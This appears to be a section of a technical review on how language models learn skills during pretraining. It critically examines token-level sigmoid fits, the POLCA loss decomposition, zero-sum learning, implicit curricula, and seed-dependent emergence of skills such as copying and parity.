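Two groups have split the loss into smaller pieces to look for hidden transitions. Wang and colleagues followed individual tokens and concluded that each token's loss changes mostly in a single step, at a time that varies widely from token to token. Kangaslahti and colleagues also split each token's loss by the direction in which the weights moved, and found sudden changes that were not visible in the token's total loss. Both methods test the conjecture much more directly than a power law in the aggregate loss does. But both assign a transition time even to a curve that has no transition, so the strength of this evidence depends heavily on the controls.

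### One sigmoid for each token

Wang and colleagues recorded the loss on every token of a fixed validation text at many checkpoints. A token here means one occurrence in one context, so the same word in two sentences counts twice. They then fitted a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, to each token's losses. For a falling loss, the curve has the form

ℓᵢ(a) ≈ cᵢ + Δᵢ / (1 + e^(λᵢ(a − τᵢ)))

where a is the position on the training or scale axis. The learning time τᵢ is the point where half of the fall is complete, Δᵢ is the size of the fall, and cᵢ is the loss that remains afterwards. The sharpness λᵢ sets the width, because going from 10% to 90% of the fall takes ln(81)/λᵢ, or about 4.4/λᵢ. A token with c = 1 and Δ = 3 starts near 4 nats, passes 2.5 nats at its learning time and ends near 1. Real losses sometimes rise, so the researchers also allowed sigmoids that go up.

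The slope of such a curve is a pulse. It is close to zero early on, peaks at τᵢ and returns to zero. The argument rests on three hypotheses about these pulses: that each token's loss changes mostly within one short stretch, that the pulses of different tokens have nearly the same shape g once their peaks are lined up, and that the shape of the aggregate curve therefore comes mainly from p(τ), the distribution of learning times. In symbols,

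L′(a) ≈ ∫ p(τ)·g(a − τ) dτ = (p∗g)(a)

L′ is the slope of the aggregate loss, and the star stands for convolution, which here means placing a copy of g at every learning time and adding up the copies. If 1,000 of a million tokens have learning times in some stretch of training, and the loss on each falls by 0.8 nats, the aggregate loss falls by 0.0008 nats over that stretch.

Wang and colleagues also suggest why the learning times might follow a power law. Language builds complicated patterns out of simpler ones. Suppose that each level of complexity has A times as many patterns as the level below, and that each pattern appears in text 1/Q times as often. The number of patterns with frequency f then grows as f^(−α), with α = ln A / ln Q. Rarer and more complicated patterns presumably take longer to learn. They also assume that a token becomes easy only when the model has learned the last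 of the patterns it depends on, which would explain why a token has one step instead of several. This assumption differs from the additive version of the quanta theory, where each quantum a token needs lowers its loss a little.

### How well the pieces add up

The experiments cover three axes (training steps, amount of data and model size), with mixture-of-experts models trained on a mix of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code:

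| Axis | Models | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | one main run, 1.5 billion parameters | 300 billion |
| Amount of data | 50 runs, 290 million parameters | 1 to 35 billion |
| Model size | 60 runs, about 400 million to 6 billion parameters | 10 billion each |

The aggregate loss followed a power law on each axis, though on the step axis only after an initial transient, and the average of the fitted sigmoids closely matched the loss. Replacing every token's pulse with the shared pulse g barely changed the slope. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with a small 19-million-parameter model without experts, using four combinations of training data and tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). The reconstruction accounted for 95.5% to 98.8% of the variation in the slope.

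Only the first row of the table shows tokens being learned during training. On the other two axes, each point represents a different amount of data or model size, with training settings tuned for it. A step there means the model predicts a token badly at one scale and well at a slightly larger one. The largest models, with about 6 billion parameters, appear only in that comparison.

The learning times look sensible. On average, the model learned tokens from books, papers and general web pages first, then those from mathematics and factual material, and finally those from code. It learned common tokens before rare ones, and tokens it could predict from a few preceding words before those that required hundreds. This order would also appear if the model learned every token gradually but at different speeds.

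### A centre for every curve

Fitting a sigmoid always produces a learning time, whether or not anything sudden happened. For example, a token's loss might fall in a straight line from 1 nat at the start of training to zero at the end. A sigmoid centred on the middle of the run, with a 10–90% width of 88% of the run, would stay within 0.08 nats of that line throughout. The noise in a single token's loss could easily hide the difference. The fit would place the learning time half-way through training, although nothing in particular happened then.

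The shared pulse has a similar weakness, because Wang and colleagues computed the pulses from the fitted sigmoids, not the raw losses. All fitted pulses therefore belong to the same family of bell-shaped curves and differ only in position, height and width. When the researchers averaged the centred pulses within each of seven kinds of text, every average had a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 with the overall average (1 means an identical shape). This is less demanding than it sounds, because two pulses of this family still have a similarity of 0.91 when one is twice as wide as the other. The result shows that kinds of text such as code and web pages have similar mixtures of fitted widths, but it doesn't show that the losses on individual tokens really fall in pulses.

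Gradual learning could even look like a shared pulse. If each token's loss decayed exponentially at its own rate, it would fall fastest at the start, with no initial plateau. On a logarithmic time axis, these curves would all have the same S-like shape, shifted left for fast tokens and right for slow ones. Sigmoids would fit them fairly well, and the fitted learning times would vary widely. The lack of an initial plateau would be much easier to see on a linear axis.

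The reconstruction of the aggregate slope can't settle the matter either. If the slope of the aggregate curve changes little over the width of g, that width hardly affects the reconstruction. In the earlier example of 10,000 skills, transitions of 10 steps and of 1,000 steps gave the same aggregate loss. Almost any smooth falling curve can be written as a sum of pulses if their positions can be chosen freely. The test could still have failed if tokens learned late had much bigger falls than tokens learned early, so it does test whether the size of the fall depends on the learning time, but it provides very little evidence about suddenness.

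The raw trajectories are better evidence. Wang and colleagues divided the step-axis run into ten equal intervals and displayed five tokens from each. The losses are noisy, but they do fall to a lower level within a limited part of the run. The researchers chose the 50 tokens by a fixed rule, but that rule selected tokens with a strong signal, which are the most likely to show a clean step. They have released a million trajectories, so others can check how typical these are. They report no test of whether a sigmoid predicts a token's loss better than a straight line, an exponential or a power law does.

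*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* did test power laws and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. The researchers pretrained OLMo-2, an open language model, with several amounts of data and logged the loss on each validation token. The curves were noisy and varied widely, with no obvious shared form. A substantial fraction of tokens fitted a power law well, but the smooth aggregate law appeared only after averaging over enough tokens. The two findings may be more compatible than they look, since a noisy curve that falls and flattens can resemble the tail of either a sigmoid or a power law. But if a large share of tokens follow power laws, then a sigmoid's learning time mostly describes how fast a token improved, and it is wrong to call that improvement a "step".

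Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, offer a reason why the loss might follow a power law in training time without a spread of learning times. A language model converts its logits into probabilities with the softmax function, and training minimises the cross-entropy, the standard loss in this field. When the correct distribution is sharply peaked, with most of the probability on a few tokens, the loss and its gradient both shrink as power laws, so learning slows as the loss falls. They derive an exponent of 1/3, meaning that eight times as much training halves the part of the loss that is still shrinking, and support it with toy models and tests on language models.

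On that account, the shape of the curve comes from the loss function and not mainly from when the model learns each token. This is hard to check against published exponents, which depend heavily on how researchers treat the loss floor, but it remains a possible alternative to the claim that learning times dominate the scaling law.

### An arithmetic task with known difficulty

The clearest steps come from synthetic data. Wang and colleagues trained a small transformer on expressions that combine addition, subtraction and multiplication modulo 23, and computed the loss only on the answer. The number of operations sets the difficulty, on a scale from 1 to 10. The model saw each of the 51.2 million examples once, over 400,000 training steps of 128 examples each.

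An untrained model that guesses among 23 answers has a loss of 3.1 nats. For all but the easiest problems, the loss started from a common plateau, dropped within a limited part of training and settled near zero. The drop came earlier for easier problems. Because the starting plateau is visible in the raw losses, the objection about gradual curves is much weaker here. When the researchers aligned the fitted pulses, a single shape accounted for 86% of their variation, and two shapes for 95%.

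The mix of difficulties also changed the total loss curve. With equal numbers of problems at each level, the loss fell almost in a straight line instead of along a power law. Wang and colleagues then trained on a mix where the share of each level fell roughly as the inverse square of its difficulty, and the reconstruction worked there too. So the timing of separate transitions can set the shape of a total loss curve, as Michaud and colleagues had found with parity puzzles. But modular arithmetic problems have one right answer and almost no partial credit, and researchers already knew that small networks learn such tasks abruptly. We can't tell from this experiment how much of ordinary text resembles modular arithmetic.

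The same two runs are the main check on whether learning times are reproducible. Of 10,000 validation problems, 5,955 had a learning time inside the observed range in both runs. These problems were learned in a similar order in each run, with a correlation of 0.87, though the agreement was weaker for problems learned late. For real text, the researchers made two extra runs and compared the curves of selected tokens. They did not report how much learning times varied between seeds across the whole validation set, and they gave no error bars for the fits.

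To test whether learning times are useful, they also stopped the arithmetic run at three points and resumed it for 10,000 steps, moving 10 percentage points of the training examples from problems the model had learned very early to a narrow group it was due to learn. With the best choice of group, the model reached a target loss 2.3 times as fast from step 100,000, 3.4 times as fast from step 200,000 and 5.6 times as fast from step 300,000. The extra practice made the transitions come earlier but left the peaks of the pulses about as high as before.

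In another version, the researchers gave wrong answers to problems making up 5% of the training set. The validation loss barely changed when the reference run had never learned those problems, but the model forgot some of what it knew when they were problems learned early. The test can't rule out gradual progress on unlearned skills, though its results could mean that a model makes no progress on a skill until shortly before the loss falls. It lasted only 2.5% as long as the original run and used problems that were still unlearned when that run ended, so any learning that was building up slowly in the weights, as in Barak and colleagues' parity networks, would not yet have shown in the loss.

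On real text, the gain was much smaller. Wang and colleagues trained a 290-million-parameter model, estimated learning times for a billion candidate tokens and ranked the training samples by the share of their tokens with learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They then resumed training from step 2,000 with more of the high-ranked samples and fewer of the low-ranked ones. The validation loss fell 11% faster. The training loss also fell faster, though towards a higher floor, so the advantage might not last through a long run.

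An 11% speed-up shows that the learning times are useful in practice, but it doesn't particularly support the claim that learning is sudden. A sample scores highly if its loss falls a lot between steps 2,000 and 3,800, and extra training on samples whose loss is falling quickly could help whether the loss falls in sudden drops or gradually.

### How long a transition lasts

How much the transitions overlap depends on the width of a typical transition relative to the length of the run. Wang and colleagues don't report this ratio. They give a median sharpness λ of 0.313 on real text, which corresponds to a 10–90% width of about 14 units of the training axis, but they don't state how many steps a unit represents. A typical transition would take up 14% of the run if a unit were 1% of the run, but only 1.4% if a unit were 0.1%.

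Transitions on individual tokens almost certainly overlap, even if each one is brief. If each of a million validation tokens had one transition lasting a thousandth of the training run, about 1,000 tokens would be in transition at an average moment.

However, many tokens can depend on one skill, so a thousand might all be improving because the model is learning a single rule of punctuation. Suppose the million tokens depended on 500 skills, with their transitions spread evenly over the run. If each transition lasted 14% of the run, the model would be learning about 70 skills at once. If each lasted 0.1%, it would usually be learning one or none, and would learn its skills in sequence. The token curves could look much the same in both cases, so they can't show that the model learns skills concurrently without an estimate of how long each transition lasts and a way to group the tokens.

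The number of skills being learned at once also depends on whether transitions get wider as training goes on. In the equations of Nam and colleagues, widths grow in proportion to the learning time, whereas a shared pulse on a linear axis means that they stay constant. With an α of 0.4, ten times as much training would multiply the number of skills being learned at once by about five if widths grow, but would cut it roughly in half if they stay constant.

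The arithmetic experiment gives mixed evidence on this. Neither the sharpness nor the size of the fitted steps showed a strong trend with learning time, which favours constant widths. But the group of problems that benefited from extra practice grew wider, from about 5% of the range of learning times at step 100,000 to 10% at step 200,000 and 20% at step 300,000. Wang and colleagues attribute this widening to the less certain order of late-learned problems, but it would also be consistent with transitions that start earlier and last longer as training proceeds. Both measures come from arithmetic problems rather than natural text, and these problems differed in difficulty, whereas the skills Nam and colleagues describe differ in frequency.

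### Splitting a token's loss by direction

A token that depends on several skills may have a smooth loss curve even if the model learns each skill suddenly. To address this, Kangaslahti and colleagues developed POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), which divides the change in each example's loss among directions in weight space.

A model's weights form a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are weights. Between two checkpoints the point moves. For a small movement, the change in the loss on an example x is roughly the sum, over a set of perpendicular directions b, of

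(slope of the loss on x along b) × (distance the weights moved along b)

If the weights move 0.02 units along b, and the loss on x falls by 5 nats per unit in that direction, POLCA attributes a fall of 0.1 nats to b. It also corrects for curvature, though this made little difference in practice. Adding up these amounts over time gives a curve, called the projected loss, for each pair of example and direction.

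The directions come from the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. At regular intervals during training, the researchers added the most sharply curved direction not already included. They expected these directions to reflect distinctions the model was learning, but some reflect weights bouncing back and forth. The researchers therefore discarded any direction where the average projected loss rose over the run. Within each remaining direction, they also discarded every token whose projected loss rose, which removed about half the tokens on average.

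They then grouped tokens whose projected losses had similar shapes, using a clustering method that can leave outliers ungrouped. They did this separately for each direction, so one token could belong to several groups.

### Carrying the one

The first test used a transformer with 9 million parameters, trained for 10,000 steps on three-digit addition. The researchers knew that the skill needed to predict a token depends on which digit of the answer it represents and whether calculating it involves carrying a 1 from the column to the right. They labelled tokens by these two properties but used the labels only after clustering, to judge the clusters.

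Clustering the ordinary losses substantially separated the digits, as expected from Nanda and Lieberum's experiment, where each digit had its own transition. But it did not separate out the tokens that needed a carry. They made up 51% of the best cluster, close to the roughly 45–50% of tens and hundreds digits that would need a carry in random sums. POLCA's best cluster was 97% carrying tokens and contained 74% of the carrying tokens that the method had not set aside.

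Kangaslahti and colleagues also tried other ways of dividing the loss, including one that credits single weights instead of directions. The last column shows the share of clusters with a breakpoint after step 1,000, when the average loss had already levelled off:

| What they clustered | Carrying tokens in the best cluster | Clusters with a late breakpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary losses | 51% | 0% |
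| Credits to single weights | 79% | 1.9% |
| Projected losses, random directions | 90% | 3.1% |
| Projected losses, curved directions from shuffled checkpoints | 86% | 30.4% |
| Projected losses, POLCA's usual directions | 97% | 35.5% |

The carrying result is good evidence that the average loss hides structure. POLCA found a real part of the addition task without any labels, and random directions recovered carrying almost as well, so the finding doesn't depend on a lucky choice of directions. But the random directions showed hardly any late breakpoints. A model can therefore treat carrying differently from the rest of addition, in a way POLCA detects, without a late and sudden breakthrough in carrying.

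### Grammar in a small English model

The second test used a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, with 12,600 validation tokens. The researchers kept 26 of 30 directions, and 22 of those had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. A description counted as simple if one or two parts of speech covered at least 70% of the cluster, either at the token itself or at one of the three positions before it. The researchers then refined the labels by hand after reading the ten most typical examples. One cluster contained predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

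The result of 22 out of 26 is hard to judge because nouns and punctuation are common in encyclopedia articles, and each cluster could qualify at any of four positions. The researchers compared POLCA with random directions for addition but not for English, so we don't know how often a random group of tokens would have received a simple label.

When Kangaslahti and colleagues clustered the English model's ordinary losses, they saw no breakthroughs except very early in training. The groups that POLCA found also had smooth ordinary losses when their projected losses changed suddenly. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, report steps in the ordinary losses of single tokens throughout a run. This difference could arise because averaging within a cluster blurs steps that come at different times, or because the two models differ greatly in size and training. Still, the studies don't simply confirm each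 other, because Wang and colleagues find transitions in how well the model predicts a token, while Kangaslahti and colleagues find them mostly in the separate contributions to that prediction.

The second kind of transition needs more justification, because any smooth curve can be written as the sum of two jagged ones. Subtracting a jagged curve from the smooth one gives the other. If the loss on a token drops sharply along one direction while other contributions keep the total smooth, the model has not suddenly become better at predicting that token. Whether it has suddenly learned something depends on whether the direction corresponds to a real mechanism. The example of carrying is a reason to think that some directions do. Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that a curved direction might mix several concepts and that the best choice of directions is an open question.

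### A breakpoint in every curve

The last column of the table depends on a formula with the same flaw as the sigmoid's centre. For a curve f, the breakpoint is the step t that maximises

[f(t + 100) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − 100)]

This compares the change over the next 100 steps with the change over the previous 100. Every curve has a point where the difference is largest, even if it is trivial. The researchers count a cluster as having a hidden breakthrough if the average breakpoint of its tokens falls after step 1,000, with no minimum size for the difference.

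A cluster of tokens whose loss doesn't change apart from random noise would still count as a hidden breakthrough. The largest difference is equally likely to fall anywhere in the run, so over 10,000 steps the average breakpoint would be near step 5,000. Random directions produced few late breakpoints, which is some reassurance that noise doesn't always produce them. But the researchers warn that weights are most likely to bounce back and forth along the strongly curved directions, so noise late in training could matter more there.

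The formula has another problem when f is a loss. Kangaslahti and colleagues use it to find the start of a breakthrough, but as printed it is largest where a falling curve slows down most abruptly, at the bottom of the drop. A breakpoint after step 1,000 may therefore mark the end of a fall that began earlier. If the curve flattens steadily with no plateau, the breakpoint only marks where the flattening is strongest.

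So the 35.5% is not an estimate of how many skills the model learned suddenly. Running the whole procedure on simulated gradual curves with realistic noise would show how many breakthroughs it finds when there are none, but the reported comparisons don't include such a test. They also come from one trained model per task, without repeated seeds. Extending the method to large models would take a lot of computing resources, since it needs frequent checkpoints and compute-heavy curvature calculations.

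### Gains on some tokens, losses on others

Both studies look mainly for improvements, but the loss on many tokens rises during training. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* measures this effect. It follows models with 14 to 472 million parameters and includes the published 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter OLMo models in its loss curves. In each model, the loss falls quickly for the first 4,000 to 6,000 steps and then slows abruptly. After that, doubling the number of steps lowers the loss by about 0.9% in the smallest model and 3.6% in the largest. Larger models also reach a lower loss before the slowdown, 2.64 nats for the largest against 4.05 for the smallest.

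The researchers attribute the slowdown to what they call zero-sum learning, in which an update that helps some tokens harms others. To measure it, they compare the loss on each token at step t with its loss at step 2t. Let M be the average size of these changes, ignoring their direction, and let D be the share that cancels out:

D = 1 − |sum of the changes| / (sum of their sizes)

D is zero if every token improves, and one if gains and losses cancel exactly. The aggregate loss changes by M·(1 − D). During the slowdown, M fell from 0.75 to 0.5 nats, and D rose from 0.5 to 0.95. Net progress per doubling of steps therefore fell by a factor of 15, from about 0.38 to 0.025 nats. The increase in cancellation accounts for a factor of 10 of that decline.

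Before the slowdown, decreases made up 75% of the total change in token losses. Afterwards they made up 52.5%, and increases made up the rest. The average token's loss still changed by half a nat as the number of steps doubled, but increases cancelled most of the decreases. D would be close to zero if each token's loss stayed high until its learning time, dropped once and then stayed there.

A single sigmoid therefore captures only the net change for a token whose loss falls, rises and falls again. Because these rises and falls largely cancel when averaged across tokens, the fitted sigmoids can reproduce the aggregate loss very well while leaving out most of what happens to individual tokens. The step that Wang and colleagues fit may be real but account for only a small part of a token's history.

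Zero-sum learning is less convincing as an explanation of the slowdown. D rises if net progress slows for any reason while token losses keep fluctuating. If the fluctuations stayed at half a nat and the model ran out of easy things to learn, D would approach one even though conflict between tokens hadn't caused the slowdown. The study reports that the gradients of different tokens also became more opposed at about the same time, which is some independent evidence. But gradients must cancel on average wherever the average loss is at a minimum, so opposition would also grow as a model approached a minimum. And the opposition was already high at the start of training.

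Whatever its cause, the cancellation fits poorly with theories that treat skills as independent. In the equations of Saxe and colleagues and of Nam and colleagues, progress on one skill never sets another back. Kangaslahti and colleagues found a small example of such a setback in their English model. Along one direction, when the projected loss fell on noun phrases that rename the noun before them, it rose on similar phrases, such as items in a list, and vice versa. The falls were generally larger than the rises, so the model still made progress overall. Two skills that interfere in this way could delay each other even while the model is learning both, and when the loss on either one drops would depend partly on the other.

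## Whether skills arrive in a fixed order or at random times

If skills can delay one another, the moment when a model learns a skill may depend on chance events in the training run. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun et al., 2026) found that quite different models pick up skills in much the same order. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen et al., 2026) found that copies of the same model learn a given skill at very different steps, and that some never learn it. These findings are compatible, but neither shows how many skills a model is learning at once.

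### The implicit curriculum

Liu and colleagues propose that different models learn skills in a similar order during pretraining, even though nobody arranges the text to teach skills in order. In this proposed "implicit curriculum," models learn simple skills before the ones that combine them.

The test used 91 small tasks, 53 simple and 38 composite. The simple tasks include copying a string, capitalising a letter, turning "run" into "running" and naming a country's capital. The composite tasks chain simple ones together, such as giving a word's "-ing" form in capitals. An answer counted as correct only if it matched exactly.

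The paper lists nine open models from four families (OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia), with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers tested about 20 checkpoints from at most the first trillion tokens of training. They counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed 80%, then used rank correlation to compare the order in which the models learned the tasks. The correlation is 1 if two models learn the tasks in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

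The average correlation between pairs of models was 0.81, and individual pairs ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came first, followed by simple string operations, then word forms, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. Multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning came late or not at all. Two LLM360 models, one trained mainly on natural language and the other with a lot of code, still had a correlation of 0.87.

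(The average covers 45 pairs, but nine models form only 36. The table of correlations includes a tenth model, a Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters, which explains the difference.)

The agreement depends on how one dates a task. In an appendix that uses the nine listed models, Liu and colleagues compared four rules:

| A task emerges when accuracy | Mean correlation | Lowest pair | Highest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
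| passes 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| passes 80% and stays there for three checkpoints | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| reaches 50% of the model's own best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| reaches 80% of the model's own best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

Their explanation is that a relative threshold can be meaningless for a weak model. If a model's best score is 10% of answers right, it reaches half of that score at 5%, when it can't really do the task. A fixed threshold is closer to the point where the skill starts to work.

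That is reasonable, but some of the agreement may also come from how the researchers ranked the tasks that a model never learned, which they put in joint last place. If two models failed the same 30% of tasks and learned the rest in unrelated orders, their rank correlation would still be about 0.65. A relative threshold mostly removes this source of agreement, because every model eventually reaches half of its own best score. Some tasks certainly belong in the last group, since the composite tasks that required spelling a word backwards usually stayed at zero throughout training. Models may be more alike in which tasks they never learn than in the order in which they learn the rest. Computing the correlation only on tasks that both models learned would separate the two effects.

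The timing data are also coarse. Liu and colleagues put the checkpoints roughly 20 billion tokens apart, though 20 checkpoints spread over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart. At either spacing, a model can learn several tasks between consecutive checkpoints, and the data can't show the order in which it learned them.

Three of the logic tasks have only 12 questions each, with two possible answers per question. A model that guesses has a 2% chance of getting at least ten right on one attempt, but about a one in three chance of doing so at least once in 20 independent attempts. The rule requiring three checkpoints in a row makes lucky passes less likely, and the correlation barely changed under it, so luck can't explain much of the agreement.

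### Parts before wholes

The curriculum hypothesis also predicts that a composite task won't emerge before its parts. This held in 54 of the 76 cases Liu and colleagues counted. In 19 cases the composite emerged before one of its parts, and in three it emerged before both. All three involved picking out the first letter of a word. The pattern is far from random, since a random order would put the composite last in only a third of cases and first in another third.

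The result is weaker evidence that the model builds the composite out of its parts, because a composite that arrived at the same checkpoint as its parts counted in favour of the hypothesis, and because composites are harder. If a model forms the "-ing" word correctly 85% of the time and capitalises correctly 85% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets both right 72% of the time. It therefore passes the 80% threshold on each part but not on the composite, even if combining them takes no further learning. A better test would compare each composite with equally hard tasks that don't share its parts.

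### Predicting a learning curve from inside the model

Liu and colleagues also tried to predict a model's accuracy on a composite task over the course of training, without testing checkpoints on that task. For each task, they averaged the model's internal activations at the point where it starts its answer, using only prompts that it answered correctly. This average, called a function vector, represents the task. They set aside one composite task at a time and predicted its learning curve from those of the other tasks, giving the most weight to tasks with similar function vectors.

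Over 26 composite tasks, the mean R² of the predicted curves ranged from 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, R² was 0.99 for translating French into capitalised English but only 0.51 for translating English into capitalised French.

R² here is the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves, so it ignores errors in their height. It also tends to be high when both curves mostly rise. For example, a straight line and a square-root curve over the same range have an R² of 0.96. The average error in accuracy is more informative, and it ranged from 7 to 20 percentage points. When the researchers predicted composite tasks from simple tasks alone, the average error across models rose from 11 points to 24, although R² fell in only seven of the nine models. Much of the predictions' success therefore came from using other composites, some of them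 very similar to the held-out task.

This method reconstructs when a model learned a task rather than forecasting it in the ordinary sense, because the fingerprint requires correct answers from a model that can already do the task. The result suggests that tasks a model handles in similar ways internally tend to have similar learning histories.

### Ten runs of the same model

Liu and colleagues had one run of each model, so they couldn't tell how much the timing would vary between runs. Baherwani and colleagues used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. After the earliest steps, these runs have a checkpoint every 1,000 of their 143,000 steps, or about every 2 billion tokens, roughly ten times as often as in the curriculum study.

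Each main test was a single prompt. The model had to finish the second copy of a string of numbers, complete a repeated word, continue a numbered list, or work out which of two people a sentence was about to name. A skill counted as emerging at the first checkpoint where the model's top prediction was correct.

All ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned to finish a string of numbers, but at widely different training steps. Some runs at smaller sizes never learned to do it, and larger models learned it earlier on average. Naming the right person was harder. At around the size of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), often most runs still couldn't do it.

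*Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a plain-language account of the same work, explains that "random" means the time a skill arrives depends on the weights a run starts from, not that chance decides at every step. Data order may matter too. Zhao and colleagues, who studied how results vary across seeds, cite earlier fine-tuning experiments in which starting weights and data order contributed about equally to the variation.

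The skill also arrived quickly. In one 410-million-parameter run, the probability of the correct number stayed near zero for most of training, then rose to about 0.6 within a very short interval. A probability can jump even when its log-odds grow steadily. But suppose the probability rose from 1% at one checkpoint to 60% at the next, 1,000 steps later. The log-odds would have risen by about 5. At that rate, a model starting from a uniform guess among 50,000 tokens would reach 60% in a little over 2,000 steps. The skill took most of training to appear, so progress must have sped up sharply just before it did.

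But a jump on one prompt is not necessarily a jump in the whole skill. Performance on different prompts for the same task jumped at different training steps, so Baherwani and colleagues concentrated on single prompts. They looked at which attention heads mattered most for each of several copying prompts in the 410-million-parameter runs. On average, 23% of the heads that mattered for any of the prompts mattered for all of them, compared with 5% expected by chance. The prompts seem to share a mechanism, and the researchers speculate that a model learns separately when to use it. The average score over hundreds of prompts could rise much more gradually than the score on any one of them.

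### Learning where to look

Baherwani and colleagues then asked what changed inside the model when a skill appeared. They ran a prompt through the first checkpoint that had the skill and recorded each head's attention pattern, which is how much the head draws on each earlier token. They then forced those patterns on the preceding checkpoint, one head at a time, without changing its weights, and kept the 16 heads that helped most.

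Imposing these patterns together recovered most of the missing skill. For the string of numbers, two heads were enough for most of the gain. One attended to the previous token and the other to the number to be copied, much like the two heads in Olsson and colleagues' circuit.

This is causal evidence that the model lacked the right attention patterns. It also means the earlier checkpoint already had most of what it needed to use the information once the right heads attended to it. The output could therefore have improved suddenly when the last missing part formed, while the other parts formed earlier, perhaps gradually. The evidence is limited because the researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they used to measure success, and they acknowledge that they tested only fairly elementary skills in models below a billion parameters.

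Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so the researchers also built a task that has one, with 16 random bits as input. Each of the 16 output bits was the parity of its own set of three input bits, the same kind of rule as in Barak and colleagues' puzzles. The loss on each output bit plateaued and then dropped abruptly. Different seeds learned the output bits in different orders and at different times. When the researchers added a bias that steered attention to the right input bits, the plateaus disappeared and the network learned the task almost immediately.

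Adding more heads also helped, even when each head became smaller. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for useful patterns independently, so a model with more heads has more chances to find one, but Barak and colleagues' results on a similar puzzle suggest that training does not search at random. Both groups found that the starting weights matter a great deal, which fits a different explanation in which some heads start slightly closer to the right pattern and training amplifies their advantage.

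### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

Random timing can also make ability look random. Suppose runs of a small model would learn a skill at steps spread evenly between 60,000 and 220,000. If training stops at step 140,000, half of the runs have the skill. If a larger model learns twice as fast, all of its runs have the skill by then. Researchers who trained only one model of each size might see a jump from nothing to mastery, even though the chance of learning the skill by that step rose more smoothly with size.

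Zhao and colleagues measured this chance directly. They trained each small model from 200 random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested it on 40 digits. As the models grew, the most common score jumped from low to high, but the fraction of runs that succeeded changed much more gradually, as did the average score of the successful runs. On a related counting task, the same training recipe produced a sharp jump with model size for one series of seeds and a nearly straight line for another.

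The change was only partly gradual, because models also needed a minimum size to succeed. Models with one layer never learned to add longer numbers, however wide they were. Successful runs appeared abruptly once models had three layers or two heads per layer, well below the size at which most seeds succeeded. With only one run at each size, the estimated threshold would probably have been too high.

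For a more realistic test, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5, an open language model, and replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights. They then trained 80 such copies on news text mixed with questions from the MMLU exam. When exam questions made up 5% of the mix, nearly every copy with half a billion parameters scored close to zero. With 10%, some stayed near zero and others scored 25% or more. With over 20%, all of them scored about 25% or higher. Copies with 1.5 billion parameters all reached that level with 10%. Guessing alone earns 25%, so the groups differed mainly in one fairly simple skill, answering in the required format.

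The split also appeared in the loss on exam questions, but the pretraining loss had a single smooth peak across the same 80 seeds. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* likewise notes that Pythia runs of the same size reached similar training losses but differed greatly in their skills.

Late learning can't explain every failure. In another experiment, small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules, the correct one based on sentence structure and a simpler one based on word order. With six layers, most random seeds produced models that always followed the correct rule, but some produced models that always followed the word-order rule, and nothing suggests that these would have switched later. Models with three layers mostly scored around 70% and followed neither rule consistently, so the larger models differed more between seeds in this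 experiment.

### One skill waiting for another

Different random seeds explain why the same skill arrives at different times in different runs, but not why a model sometimes seems to learn skills one after another within a run. *Physics of Skill Learning* offers two explanations for this domino effect, in which learning of one skill speeds up just as another is finished.

The first is competition between skills. Some optimisers use mainly the sign of each weight's gradient and move every weight by a similar amount. If two skills affect the same weights and one appears in the data ten times as often, the common skill determines nearly all the signs. The rare skill makes little progress until the common one is almost learned and its gradient shrinks. In the paper's network with two independent parity puzzles, the rarer one took about twice as long to learn as the common one, though its frequency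 would suggest ten times as long.

The paper reduces this competition to a simple equation. Let uᵢ be the part of skill i that the model hasn't learned yet, which starts at 1, and let pᵢ be the skill's frequency. Then

duᵢ/dt = −η·pᵢ·uᵢ / (p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + N₀)

η sets the overall speed, and N₀ represents effort lost to noise. The denominator is the total demand from all the skills. As common skills near completion, this demand falls and the model learns the other skills faster.

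Every skill has the same denominator, so the logarithms of the uᵢ always stay in proportion to the frequencies. For two skills, this gives u₂ = u₁^(p₂/p₁). We can use it to see how far the rarer skill has got when the common one is 90% learned:

| Frequency of the rarer skill, relative to the common one | Share of the rarer skill learned |
|---|---|
| 1/100 | 2% |
| 1/10 | 21% |
| 1/2 | 68% |
| 9/10 | 87% |

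Skills are learned one after another only if their frequencies are very far apart. If the kth skill's frequency is proportional to k^(−1.4), as in the examples used for the quanta theory, then by the time the 10th skill is 90% learned, the 90th is 10% learned, so about 80 skills are being learned at once. The paper notes that its toy model showed the domino effect only when frequencies differed steeply, and only for the first few skills.

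The effect also depends on the optimiser. In the toy model, it was robust when the optimiser used only the signs of the gradients. It disappeared with ordinary gradient descent, where the rare skill took longer to learn in proportion to its rarity. Adam, which is closer to what developers use for language models, gave intermediate results. However, the network trained on two puzzles used Adam and did show the effect.

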